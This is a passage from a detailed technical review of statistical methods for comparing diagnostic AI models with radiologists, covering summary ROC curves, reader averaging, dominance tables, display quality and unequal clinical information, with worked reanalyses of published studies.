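
Each reader has a higher sensitivity than the AI at that reader's own false-positive rate, but the AI is above the readers' average point. Averaging understates the readers' performance. At a false-positive rate of 0.25, their shared curve reaches a sensitivity of 0.843, which is 0.087 higher than the average point. A paper that plotted only the average point would report that the AI had outperformed the average radiologist.

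An ROC curve bows upward, so the average of several points on it lies below it. *Human Versus Machine* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) makes the same argument about a model that some human beats at every operating point. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a similar case, in which the doctors' points lie on a curve above the algorithm's but their average falls below the algorithm's curve.

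Averaging single-point AUROCs doesn't help either. The three readers' values are 0.733, 0.800 and 0.727, with a mean of 0.753, although each reader's AUROC under the model is 0.883.

Merry and colleagues write that averaging always underestimates the humans. It does when readers share a curve but use different thresholds, by an amount that depends on how far apart the readers are. If their false-positive rates were 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the average point would lie only about 0.005 below the curve. If the readers all had the same false-positive rate and differed only in sensitivity, averaging would introduce no such error. A study can plot the individual readers to check how they differ.

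### Summary ROC curves

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer propose fitting a curve through the readers' points and using the area under it. Researchers already do this in meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, with studies in place of readers. Each study reports a sensitivity and a specificity, often at different thresholds, and a summary ROC curve describes the test as a whole. In a blog post also called *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner recalls trying various ways to fit a curve to doctors' decisions until Palmer asked whether this wasn't simply meta-analysis.

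The input is a table for each reader with four counts: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The researchers then choose a family of curves. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer used a "proportional hazards" model, in which one number, θ, describes a reader:

Sensitivity = (false-positive rate)^θ

AUROC = 1 ÷ (1 + θ)

A smaller θ means a better reader. For the middle reader, θ = ln 0.80 ÷ ln 0.20 = 0.139, which gives an AUROC of 0.878. The strict and lenient readers have θ values of 0.221 and 0.068. The simple average of all three is 0.143, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. This is much closer to the binormal AUROC of 0.883 than the 0.753 from averaging single-point AUROCs.

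Actual software weights readers by how many cases they read, rather than taking a simple average. The random-effects version that Oakden-Rayner and Palmer recommend also allows for other differences between readers, such as inconsistency or different sets of cases, so its confidence interval reflects the number of readers as well as the number of patients.

They applied the method to several well-known studies, including these three:

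| Study | Human readers | AI's AUROC | Readers' summary AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esteva and colleagues, skin cancer | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (95% CI 0.96 to 0.98) |
| Bien, Rajpurkar and colleagues, knee MRI | Radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons | 0.937 (0.895 to 0.980) | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
| CheXNet, pneumonia on chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

Using the summary curve reverses the skin cancer result, putting the dermatologists 0.03 ahead of the AI. Esteva and colleagues had asked dermatologists whether each lesion needed a biopsy, and the average dermatologist in their plot fell inside the AI's curve. Judging by the shape of the curve, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer count only 4 of the 22 dermatologists as worse than that average point, so it poorly represents a typical member of the group.

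For knee MRI, the original researchers found no significant difference between the AI and the doctors in detecting any abnormality. The re-analysis gives the same result, although the doctors' average point again lies below their summary curve.

For CheXNet, from the group behind MURA, the re-analysis mainly makes the AI's lead less certain. The four radiologists' average point was already close to the summary curve, so averaging had understated their performance only slightly, and the AI remains 0.04 ahead in AUROC. The original paper reported that the AI was significantly better on the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. But the test set had only about 60 cases of pneumonia, and the interval for the radiologists' summary AUROC easily includes the AI's 0.77. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer call the evidence for a meaningful difference "not compelling",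 though they could not test the difference formally because they had no confidence interval for the AI.

### How reliable the fitted curve is

The data behind these re-analyses are rough because, for most of the studies, including McKinney and colleagues' breast screening study, Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each reader's sensitivity and specificity by eye from a published figure. They had raw data only for a skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues with 301 readers, where the average points also lay well below the summary curves.

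Small errors in reading the plot matter most near its left edge. Under the proportional hazards model, a reader with a sensitivity of 0.70 has an AUROC of 0.916 at a false-positive rate of 0.02 and 0.928 at 0.01, so an error of one percentage point changes the AUROC by 0.012. Such errors would partly cancel across 22 dermatologists, so they probably don't explain a difference of 0.03 unless most were in the same direction.

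A greater difficulty is that the AUROC covers false-positive rates at which no reader works. How much this matters depends on the highest false-positive rate among the readers. The lenient reader has a sensitivity of 0.954 at a false-positive rate of 0.50, so the right half of the plot can add only between 0.477 and 0.500 to the AUROC. If the strict reader were the only one, the curve would be extrapolated beyond a false-positive rate of 0.05, and that region could add anything from 0.489 to 0.950.

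The extrapolation comes from the chosen family of curves. The next table lists an AUROC for each of the three readers under three families, calculated from that reader's point alone. The second column assumes that the reader's suspicion varies 1.43 times as much among diseased patients as among healthy ones, which is plausible when a disease ranges from obvious to barely visible.

| Reader | Binormal, equal spread | Binormal, unequal spread | Proportional hazards |
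|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.819 |
| Middle | 0.883 | 0.879 | 0.878 |
| Lenient | 0.883 | 0.916 | 0.936 |

The curve families give nearly the same result for the middle reader, whose sensitivity equals their specificity, but differ by up to 0.064 for the strict reader, which is more than the gap in any of the three re-analyses. A summary curve is therefore most trustworthy when the readers' points are spread around the bend of the curve, and least trustworthy when all the readers are strict. Researchers can fit several families and report the range. If they have points from several readers, rather than a single point, they can also check which family fits best.

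Even a well-fitting curve assumes that the readers differ mainly in their thresholds. Feng and colleagues studied how doctors in a national programme of pre-pregnancy checkups in China predicted abnormal births. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the false-positive rate averaged 0.236 with a standard deviation of 0.230. Some rarely called a pregnancy risky, and others called nearly all of them risky. The points were scattered too widely for a single curve, and they conclude that the doctors differed in skill as well as in caution. If the more skilled readers in a study are also the more lenient ones, a curve through their points will be steeper than any individual reader's curve.

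Oakden-Rayner mentions two further problems with summary curves. Some simulation studies have found that they still underestimate performance. The method also understates the variation due to cases, because readers in a typical study all see the same patients, whereas the studies in a meta-analysis have separate ones. Oakden-Rayner still considers the summary curve better than the average point, and the worked example supports this for readers of equal skill.

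Rajpurkar and colleagues made one of the earlier attempts at a human curve, for a later chest X-ray model. They fitted a smooth curve called a constrained spline to the radiologists' points. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer object that this method assumed a symmetrical ROC curve and that its confidence interval ignored the variation between readers.

### The case against any human curve

Merry and colleagues doubt that researchers should draw a human ROC curve. They discuss the convex hull, a line stretched over the outermost human points and the two corners of the plot. A model's owner can choose any threshold on the model's curve, but a doctor has one threshold, shaped by training and what happens to patients. Doctors therefore cluster in the part of the plot that suits their work. Elsewhere the hull is just a straight line, which may understate how well doctors would perform if asked to work there.

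They conclude that the hull can only underestimate the humans. That holds if the points are exact, but a real study has a limited number of cases, and the hull passes through the readers who did best on them and leaves out everyone below. Luck can therefore push the hull up while the gaps between readers pull it down, and either effect might be larger.

The objection also applies, less directly, to a fitted summary curve. The fitted curve doesn't use straight lines, but it still assigns the readers a performance at thresholds they never use. If almost no radiologist would accept a false-positive rate of 0.60, whether the AI or the radiologists would do better at that rate hardly matters to patients, yet that region counts towards the AUROC as much as any other.

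Another approach is to compare the AI with people at a matched sensitivity or specificity, often around 0.90. Merry and colleagues consider this the most informative of the common methods, but they object that researchers have to choose the points of comparison and usually choose only one or two.

They propose a dominance table instead, adapted from a 1998 method by Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi for comparing computer models. It asks which operating point, human or machine, does the least harm under given conditions. If π is the share of patients with the disease, the expected harm per patient is:

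Harm = π × (1 − sensitivity) × harm of a missed case + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × harm of a false alarm

Dividing by π and by the harm of a missed case leaves a quantity that depends on the conditions through a single number, g:

(1 − sensitivity) + g × (1 − specificity)

g = (healthy patients ÷ diseased patients) × (harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a missed case)

For each value of g, one operating point has the lowest total. The table below shows the method's results for the strict, middle and lenient readers and the AI with an AUROC of 0.85. The middle column converts g into a judgement about harm for a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease.

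| g | Harm of a missed case, relative to a false alarm | Least harmful choice |
|---|---|---|
| Above 7.8 | Less than 1.1 times | AI, very high threshold |
| 1.9 to 7.8 | 1.1 to 4.7 times | Strict reader |
| 0.51 to 1.9 | 4.7 to 18 times | Middle reader |
| 0.12 to 0.51 | 18 to 75 times | Lenient reader |
| Below 0.12 | More than 75 times | AI, very low threshold |

The AI outperforms the readers only at the two extremes, where none of them operate. Comparing it with the readers' average point would have favored the AI, while using a summary curve would have favored the readers. The table is more useful to a hospital than either comparison, provided the hospital can judge how bad a missed case is.

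Merry and colleagues illustrate the method with diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors can detect in photographs of the retina. They compare two models with 15 specialists, first for screening a population in which 17.7% have the disease. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, one of the models does best in their table, and they suggest running it at a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.60. Patients who test positive then go to a clinic. Merry and colleagues assume that 41% of these patients have the disease and that a false alarm at this stage is five times as harmful as a missed case. One of the specialists then does best. They recommend the model for screening and specialists for the follow-up, which they could not have worked out from a single AUROC.

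However, some of the arithmetic is wrong. At 17.7% prevalence, the suggested operating point produces 16.5 true positives and 32.9 false positives per 100 people, so 33% of those who test positive have the disease, whereas Merry and colleagues put the figure at 41%. The operating point also doesn't fit the assumption that a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, because the model would misclassify 34 people in 100, while declaring everyone healthy would misclassify only 18. It makes sense only if a missed case is at least twice as harmful as a false alarm, which may well be true of an eye disease that can cause blindness. These problems probably come from Merry and colleagues' written definition of g, which uses the ratio of diseased to healthy patients instead of healthy to diseased.

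These errors are easy to correct and don't undermine the method. A harder problem, which Merry and colleagues acknowledge, is that the table doesn't account for chance. Each human entry comes from whichever of the 15 specialists did best on that set of images, partly through luck. The AI is therefore compared with the top scorer, although a patient at the clinic will usually see one of the other 14.

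Feng and colleagues compare the algorithm with one doctor at a time. If a doctor's point lies below the algorithm's curve, some threshold gives the algorithm the same false-positive rate and a higher sensitivity. They count this as evidence against the doctor only if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, given the limited number of patients that doctor has seen. With an AUROC just above 0.68, their algorithm outperformed 46.1% of the doctors in the checkup programme. This method needs no human curve, but it needs hundreds of decisions per doctor, more than most reader studies collect.

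### A prostate MRI comparison

The single-point problem probably affects a recent study of prostate cancer on MRI. In *Prostate-Specific Foundation Models for Enhanced Detection of Clinically Significant Cancer*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) compared a model called ProViCNet with radiologists on about 90 patients. These patients later had their prostates removed, so the tissue could show where the cancer was. The AUROC was 0.907 for the AI and 0.805 for the radiologists (p < 0.001 for the difference). The journal version, *Enhancing foundation model transfer for prostate cancer detection with patch-level contrastive learning* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2026), reports the same AUROCs.

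The AI found somewhat more cancer than the radiologists (sensitivity 0.880 versus 0.825) but raised many more false alarms (specificity 0.654 versus 0.799).

Lee and colleagues do not state how they calculated the radiologists' AUROC. For the AI, they divided each prostate into six regions, treated cancerous areas as positive and cancer-free regions as negative, and scored each one by the 90th percentile of the AI's pixel values. Earlier work from the same Stanford group suggests that the radiologists, unlike the AI, did not have finely graded scores.

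Seetharaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *Automated detection of aggressive and indolent prostate cancer on magnetic resonance imaging*, took outlines that radiologists had drawn around suspicious areas in routine care and gave every pixel inside them a probability of 1.00. A region scored by the 90th percentile of its pixel values then gets a yes-or-no score, 1 if the outline covers more than about a tenth of the region and 0 otherwise. The paper reports only sensitivity and specificity for the radiologists, because an AUROC "would not be comparable" with the AI's.

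Later papers from the group did report AUROCs for radiologists. *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning* (Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.75 to 0.84 for radiologists' outlines measured against pathology. *Multimodal MRI-Ultrasound AI for Prostate Cancer Detection Outperforms Radiologist MRI Interpretation* (Jahanandish, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reported 0.79, close to the 0.785 that the straight-line formula gives for the radiologists' sensitivity of 0.79 and specificity of 0.78.

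The same check on Lee and colleagues' figures points the same way. They report results both averaged over patients and pooled over individual lesions:

| | Reported AUROC | Straight lines through the point | Equal-variance binormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, per patient | 0.907 | 0.767 | 0.867 |
| Radiologists, per patient | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.895 |
| AI, per lesion | 0.867 | 0.764 | 0.859 |
| Radiologists, per lesion | 0.771 | 0.787 | 0.870 |

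The radiologists' reported AUROCs are close to the straight-line figures, and the AI's are closer to the binormal ones. We would expect this if the AI gave graded scores and the radiologists gave yes-or-no decisions.

The match isn't exact. Bhattacharya and colleagues calculated their measures for each patient and then averaged them, and a patient without any cancer-free region has a sensitivity but no AUROC. If Lee and colleagues did the same, this could explain the difference between 0.805 and 0.812. It can't explain the difference between 0.771 and 0.787, because a purely yes-or-no score on the same lesions would have to match the formula. Lee and colleagues may have used slightly different cases for the two calculations (they report 93 patients in the text and 91 in the results table), or a score with a few extra levels. A very coarse score is the most likely explanation, but confirming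 it would require the original calculation.

If the radiologists' score was that coarse, the binormal figure of 0.895 is a fairer comparison for the AI's 0.907, and the AI's lead shrinks from 0.102 to 0.012. Per lesion, the radiologists would lead by 0.003. If we compared both on yes-or-no decisions alone, the radiologists would lead by 0.045 per patient, because the AI's operating point gives only 0.767.

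The correction doesn't always remove the AI's lead. In Jahanandish and colleagues' study of 110 patients, the AI and the radiologists had the same sensitivity, 0.79, but the AI had a higher specificity, 0.88 against 0.78. The binormal model raises the radiologists' area under the curve from 0.79 to 0.87, still 0.03 below the AI's 0.90. The AI used ultrasound images as well as MRI, while the radiologists read only MRI.

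Lee and colleagues could avoid most of these assumptions by setting ProViCNet's threshold to match the radiologists' specificity of 0.799 and checking whether its sensitivity exceeds their 0.825. The published figures don't show whether it would. At that specificity, the AI's sensitivity would be 0.85 on a binormal curve with an AUROC of 0.907, but 0.77 on a binormal curve through its reported operating point.

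## Displays, image files and viewing software

The accuracy of radiologists also depends on how well they can see the images. In a hospital, they read scans at a diagnostic workstation, a computer with medical-grade screens and access to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where the hospital stores its scans. In a study, they may read in a web browser on a laptop, from files much smaller than the originals. A finding that is invisible on that screen still counts as a miss by the radiologist.

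### What a diagnostic workstation provides

Medical-grade screens are much brighter than office screens. *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy* (Caglar and Serin, 2026) compared three monitors in an emergency department. The medical monitor had a luminance of 1,200 candelas per square metre (cd/m²) and cost $1,500, while the standard office monitor had 250 cd/m² and cost $90. A brighter screen makes it easier to tell dark greys apart, especially in a well-lit room.

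The shades of grey also have to look evenly spaced. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is the standard for medical images, and its *Grayscale Standard Display Function* (2026) defines mathematically how bright a screen should make each grey value. Calibrating screens this way improves contrast and makes images look consistent across them, according to *Human Factors and Human-Computer Considerations in Teleradiology and Telepathology*. *Technical requirements and optimization strategies for home-based teleradiology workstations* reports that the best medical displays stay accurate for thousands of hours, whereas consumer displays can drift after a few hundred.

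The workstation's software lets radiologists scroll through the slices of a scan, magnify details, put an earlier scan next to the new one and adjust the "window", the range of values that the screen spreads over its shades of grey. A CT scan can store 4,096 levels of density, but an ordinary screen has only 256 shades. With a window 400 levels wide, each shade covers about 1.6 levels, so a tumour 12 levels darker than the tissue around it differs by seven or eight shades. If researchers export all 4,096 levels to an image file with 256 shades, each shade covers 16 levels and the tumour may disappear, in which case adjusting the window afterwards cannot restore it.

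Professional standards set minimum requirements for these screens. According to *Performance of primary diagnostic monitors (PDMs) over time*, the American Association of Physicists in Medicine separates primary displays, on which doctors interpret images, from secondary displays, which are for all other medical uses. The display manufacturer EIZO says the American College of Radiology recommends a brightness of at least 350 cd/m², or 420 cd/m² for mammography, in a room lit to 20 to 40 lux. The emergency department in Caglar and Serin's study was lit to about 500 lux.

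Apart from a few state and city rules, legal requirements in the United States cover only mammography displays, according to *Comparative Analysis of Total Cost of Ownership*. All these standards concern patient care, and researchers can ask radiologists to read past cases on almost any screen.

### Which findings a small image can hide

Chest X-rays show why the damage depends on the finding. A full-size digital image has about 2,000 × 2,500 pixels, according to *Assessing the Impact of Image Resolution on Deep Learning*. If the image covers an area 43 cm high, shrinking it has these effects:

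| Image height | Size of one pixel | Nodule 6 mm wide | Line 1 mm wide | Heart 15 cm wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 pixels | 0.17 mm | 35 pixels | 6 pixels | 870 pixels |
| 1,024 pixels | 0.42 mm | 14 pixels | 2 pixels | 360 pixels |
| 512 pixels | 0.84 mm | 7 pixels | 1 pixel | 180 pixels |
| 224 pixels | 1.92 mm | 3 pixels | ½ pixel | 78 pixels |

A radiologist can still recognise an enlarged heart in the smallest version, because 78 pixels are plenty to compare the heart's width with the chest's. A small pneumothorax may show only as a thin line at the edge of the collapsed lung, and that line blurs into its surroundings once it is narrower than a pixel. Seeing a faint nodule depends more on contrast, so a dim or badly calibrated screen can hide it even at full resolution.

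A low-resolution screen does less harm than a low-resolution image file, because a radiologist can zoom in on a full-size X-ray to see the detail, even on a laptop screen 900 pixels high, provided the viewing software has a zoom function and the radiologist takes the time to use it.

### Experiments with medical and consumer screens

Ridley (2014), in *Consumer-grade displays can tackle image viewing*, reports an experiment by Antonio Salazar and colleagues in Bogotá. Six radiologists read 76 chest X-rays on a $15,000 medical display, an $862 office monitor and a $780 laptop, each with and without DICOM calibration. The researchers excluded obvious lesions and used CT scans as the reference standard. The radiologists had these average AUROCs:

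| Screen | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Medical display | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Office monitor | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Laptop | 0.97 | 0.90 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The laptop did best without calibration and worst with it, which looks like chance, and all three screens average between 0.92 and 0.94 across the two columns. However, the experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter in practice. Even a difference of 0.10 was not significant, and the AI's lead in PANORAMA was only 0.04. The experiment was also unlikely to reveal the medical display's advantage in greyscale, because the researchers had printed the X-rays on film and scanned them back in with 256 shades of grey.

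In *Medical Grade vs Off-the-Shelf Color Displays*, Krupinski (2009) had six observers read 50 chest X-rays, half of them with a single lung nodule, on a medical-grade colour display and a high-end consumer one. Krupinski set the brightness to imitate a year of use. The AUROC was higher on the medical-grade display, though only just significantly (p = 0.047), and eye tracking suggested that the observers also searched more efficiently on it. The display manufacturer Barco commissioned the study, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Medical grade PACS displays outshine consumer models*.

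In *The influence of a perceptually linearized display on observer performance*, Krupinski and Roehrig (2000) had six radiologists read 50 pairs of mammograms on two cathode-ray monitors, only one of which was calibrated to space its greys to suit human vision. The radiologists detected masses and small calcium deposits significantly better on the calibrated one (p = 0.003). Salazar and colleagues suggest that calibration made no clear difference in their experiment because modern monitors have factory settings that already resemble the DICOM standard.

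Other comparisons found few differences. Diagnostic Imaging describes a test in which radiologists saw no difference between a medical and a consumer monitor on 117 of 121 X-rays, 91 of which had subtle findings. The findings they missed on the consumer monitor included two rib fractures. *Tablets as an Option for Telemedicine* found no significant difference in how accurately radiologists detected brain aneurysms on tablets and on medical workstations.

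Caglar and Serin asked five emergency physicians, not radiologists, to diagnose 150 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. By majority vote, the physicians were right on 98.7% of images with an office monitor and on 100% with a medical monitor. They also scored 100% on a $268 consumer monitor with a higher resolution. The difference was two images, but the cases were so easy that a larger difference could hardly have appeared. The physicians found MRI scans easier to diagnose on the medical monitor, rating the ease of diagnosis at 10 out of 10, compared with 7.2 on the office monitor.

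### Experiments with resolution and compression

In *Effects of luminance and resolution on observer performance with chest radiographs* (Herron, 2000), six radiologists read 529 chest X-rays on a special light box at three levels of brightness and three pixel sizes. Brightness significantly affected the detection of pneumothorax, interstitial disease and rib fractures, while pixel size significantly affected only the detection of pneumothorax. Herron concluded that display quality is unlikely to affect diagnosis if pixels are no larger than 0.4 mm and brightness is at least 260 cd/m². On a standard 35 × 43 cm film, 0.4 mm pixels give an image of about 875 × 1,075 pixels, close to the 1,024-pixel images used in some AI studies.

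In *Subtle pulmonary abnormalities* (Otto, Bernhardt and colleagues, 1998), however, five radiologists looking for simulated lesions on a model of a human chest did significantly worse on a monitor with 1,024 × 1,024 pixels than on film. They had particular trouble with lines, net-like shadows and catheters. On a monitor with 2,560 × 2,048 pixels, they saw the lesions nearly as well as on film. Systematic magnification improved the results on the smaller monitor but took much longer, so a low-resolution screen could put radiologists at a greater disadvantage when their time is limited.

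Above about 2,000 pixels, more resolution seems to add nothing. Miró, Leung and colleagues (2001), in *Digital storage phosphor chest radiography*, printed chest X-rays of 160 patients at two resolutions and had six radiologists rate them, with CT as the reference standard:

| Finding | AUROC at 1,760 × 2,140 | AUROC at 3,520 × 4,280 |
|---|---|---|
| Lung opacities up to 2 cm | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Lung opacities over 2 cm | 0.86 | 0.85 |
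| Subtle interstitial disease | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Abnormalities of the central chest | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Abnormalities of the lining of the lungs | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The radiologists did poorly on small opacities at both resolutions. Some lesions are hard to see on a chest X-ray, so a low human AUROC does not by itself show that the display was bad.

Compression saves space by discarding detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. In *Assessment of visually lossless irreversible image compression*, five observers compared compressed chest X-rays with the originals at double magnification. Four began to see a difference when the files had shrunk to between an eighth and a sixteenth of their original size. A visible difference does not necessarily affect the diagnosis. *Perceived Sufficiency of Full-Field Digital Mammograms* found that readers considered mammograms compressed to a twentieth or a fortieth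 of their size just as adequate for comparison with the next year's images, but they were judging usefulness and did not have to find cancers.

The experiments suggest that display quality matters little for large opacities on chest X-rays or for aneurysms on adjustable scans. It can matter for pneumothorax, interstitial disease, rib fractures, faint nodules and the fine details of mammograms. The experiments do not measure the loss in accuracy precisely enough to correct a published AUROC gap of a few hundredths.

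### Models that use small images

Researchers typically train image networks on small images, 224 × 224 or 256 × 256 pixels, to save computation. A 224 × 224 image has about 1% of the pixels of a full-size chest X-ray. *MetaChest* describes the best resolution for chest X-rays as an open question.

Lower image resolution can make models less accurate too. In *Exploiting Patch Sizes and Resolutions for Multi-Scale Deep Learning*, halving the resolution of mammograms lowered the model's AUROC by 0.028 on one dataset and 0.105 on another. The second loss is larger than most AUROC gaps that studies report between AI and radiologists.

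Studies sometimes use different image sizes for radiologists and models. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* compared radiologists with a model called CheXNeXt. The radiologists read images of 1,024 pixels and the model used images of 512, while a clinic would usually display more than 2,000. The researchers considered their results a conservative estimate of both the radiologists' and the model's performance.

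The radiologists viewed images at twice the model's resolution, but this did not necessarily give them an advantage. The model was tested on images of the size it was trained on, whereas the radiologists had trained on full-size images and were tested on smaller ones. In a hospital, the software would shrink its own copy of the X-ray and the radiologist would still have the original. Giving both the same small file is therefore a fair test only of which can interpret that file better. To find out which would do better in a clinic, researchers should give the radiologists the full image even if the model cannot use it.

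### An international comparison in a web viewer

*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023) compared 204 radiologists from 11 countries with eight commercial AI models. The radiologists read chest X-rays, mammograms and fluorography images (a type of chest X-ray that some countries use for screening) on a web platform and rated each case from 1 (definitely without pathology) to 5 (definitely with pathology). They knew the patient's age and sex but had no clinical history.

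| Images | Cases analysed | AI's AUROC | Radiologists' AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 90 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Fluorography | 162 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Mammography, all readers | 151 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| All combined | 403 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Arzamasov and colleagues list the web viewer's limited functions and the missing clinical information among the study's limitations. Both would normally make radiologists less accurate, yet the radiologists still beat the AI by 0.09 overall. A better viewer would therefore probably have widened the gap.

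However, the researchers calculated the 0.96 AUROC from the median of the radiologists' ratings for each case, so it is not the AUROC of a typical radiologist. Taking the median works like a vote and removes many individual mistakes. If five radiologists were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 94% of the time. Real radiologists tend to get the same difficult cases wrong, so the gain is smaller, but it could still offset the harm from poor viewing software. The AI's scores were also averages, but over only two to four models for each type of image.

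Voting cannot correct an error that the display causes every reader to make. If a fracture is invisible in the viewer, all the radiologists miss it, and their median rating is wrong too. The researchers also excluded any case that more than half of the readers rated 3, the category for questionable or unreadable images. This may have removed some of the cases in which the viewer did the most harm. The study therefore doesn't show how much the viewer impaired the radiologists' performance.

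### Still images of a moving examination

When a study reduces an ultrasound examination to a few saved images, the examination loses resolution, and readers can't move the probe across a lump, tilt it or look again at anything suspicious. They see only the slices that someone else chose.

In *Deep learning-assisted diagnosis of benign and malignant parotid tumors based on ultrasound*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested six radiologists on still images of tumours in the parotid gland, a salivary gland in front of the ear. The internal test set had 192 images of 89 tumours, 25 of them malignant. The AI's AUROC was 0.947, and the radiologists' AUROCs ranged from 0.591 to 0.776. Jiang and colleagues attribute the radiologists' poor results partly to benign and malignant tumours looking similar, and partly to the use of still images.

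The form of the answers explains much of the gap. The radiologists answered only benign or malignant, and each one's published AUROC equals (sensitivity + specificity) ÷ 2, the straight-line formula for a single point. The AI had a graded score. Treating both in the same way gives these figures:

| | Published AUROC | Straight lines through the point | Equal-variance binormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.947 | 0.855 | 0.943 |
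| Best radiologist | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.862 |
| Average of six radiologists | 0.706 | 0.706 | 0.792 |

The AI's lead over the best radiologist shrinks from 0.171 to about 0.08, and its lead over the average from 0.241 to about 0.15. The still images could account for some of the remaining lead, but the radiologists' experience clearly also matters. The two most junior radiologists, with four and five years of experience, found only 44% and 25% of the malignant images, while the other four found 71% to 80%.

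Jiang and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which ultrasound had a sensitivity of 66% for malignant salivary gland tumours. The four more experienced radiologists had higher sensitivity than that with still images, so there is no obvious sign that they missed more cancers than usual. This is weak evidence, because the patients differed and a radiologist can raise sensitivity by calling more tumours malignant.

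The study seems to have scored the radiologists on each image separately. One senior radiologist had a sensitivity of 0.727, which matches 40 out of 55 images but is impossible with 25 malignant tumours. This scoring made the task even less like an examination, because a tumour had two images on average and a doctor would give one diagnosis for the whole tumour.

The AI also used still images, which the researchers had cropped around the tumour and shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. But it had trained on 1,638 such images with known diagnoses, so still images were its normal input. To measure how much using still images hurt the radiologists' performance, the researchers would need to show them video of the same tumours or have them examine new patients in person.

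### Measuring the effect within a study

Researchers can test their display by having the same radiologists read some of the cases on both the study display and a diagnostic workstation. Half of the readers should start with the study display and half with the workstation, so that practice does not favour either. A gap of several weeks between readings reduces the chance that they remember the cases. The clinical history, rating scale and time limit have to stay the same, because changing them could also affect the results.

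The subset should include many subtle findings that a poor display could hide. If it contained only large tumours, the researchers might see no effect even if the display hid every small one. They should then report the effect for each type of finding, because the overall loss on a subset with many subtle cases is larger than the loss on the whole test set.

Radiologists also change their answers when nothing about the display has changed. In *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography*, five readers looked for pneumothorax on the same conventional X-rays twice:

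| Reader | First AUROC | Second AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.923 | −0.030 |
| 2 | 0.931 | 0.966 | +0.035 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.955 | −0.004 |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.950 | −0.011 |
| 5 | 0.865 | 0.827 | −0.038 |

The average AUROC fell by only 0.010, but the changes for individual readers have a standard deviation of 0.028. With five readers, the 95% confidence interval for the average change is about ±0.035, so a workstation test of the same size could miss a display effect of 0.03. With 20 equally variable readers, the interval would shrink to about ±0.013. Using a small subset of cases would make each reader's AUROC noisier and the interval wider.

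An easier check is to compare the study readings with the original hospital reports, as Agarwal and colleagues did in their slider experiment. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the display, because the radiologists who wrote the reports may also have had more information about the patient.

### Labels made on the same displays

Poor displays can also affect the reference standard. If the radiologists who label the test images miss a small pneumothorax because the image file is too small, the patient counts as healthy. A radiologist or an AI that detects the pneumothorax is then marked wrong, with a false positive, and one that misses it is marked correct. Testing the readers again at a workstation would not fix this, because their better readings would still be scored against the faulty labels.

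The radiologists in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* viewed X-rays as PNG files of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and labelled them in a custom tool. The researchers acknowledge that radiologists normally use a PACS with DICOM images, often with a side view and earlier scans, and might perform differently under those conditions. On one test set, the expert consensus agreed closely with labels that software had extracted from the original radiology reports (Cohen's kappa of 0.939).

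This suggests that the small files and the custom tool did little to impair radiologists' judgment of whether an X-ray was normal. The agreement is weaker evidence about individual findings. A patient with a large pleural effusion and a tiny nodule counts as abnormal even if the radiologist misses the nodule, so agreement could be high even if the display obscured some of the disease.

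## Unequal information: clinical history, earlier scans and hidden cues

Radiologists in a hospital usually know why a patient is having a scan. They may learn of a fever, a fall or an earlier cancer from the request, and they can often compare the scan with previous ones. Many imaging models receive only the current image, although some also get laboratory results, measurements or text. A difference in AUROC between a model and radiologists can therefore reflect unequal information as well as unequal skill.

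Suppose an AI and a radiologist are equally good at reading a type of scan, each with an AUROC of 0.883 from the image alone. The patient's history would give an AUROC of 0.664 on its own. The gap then depends on who gets the history:

| Who has the history | AI's AUROC | Radiologist's AUROC | AUROC gap | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the radiologist | 0.883 | 0.897 | −0.014 | A radiologist's usual job against software limited to the image |
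| Neither | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0 | Skill at reading the image |
| Both | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0 | Performance of the whole diagnostic job |
| Only the AI | 0.897 | 0.883 | +0.014 | The value of the extra data together with the AI |

A developer who wants to know whether the software detects more on the scan than a radiologist does needs to compare them without giving either the clinical history. A hospital considering replacing a radiologist's reading with the AI's needs to give each all the information it would have in normal practice.

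### How much a second source of information adds

The figures in the table come from the equal-variance binormal model. The image has a d′ of 1.683 and the history a d′ of 0.6. If the two are independent among patients with the same disease status, they combine as follows:

d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²) = √(1.683² + 0.6²) = 1.787

AUROC = Φ(1.787 ÷ √2) = 0.897

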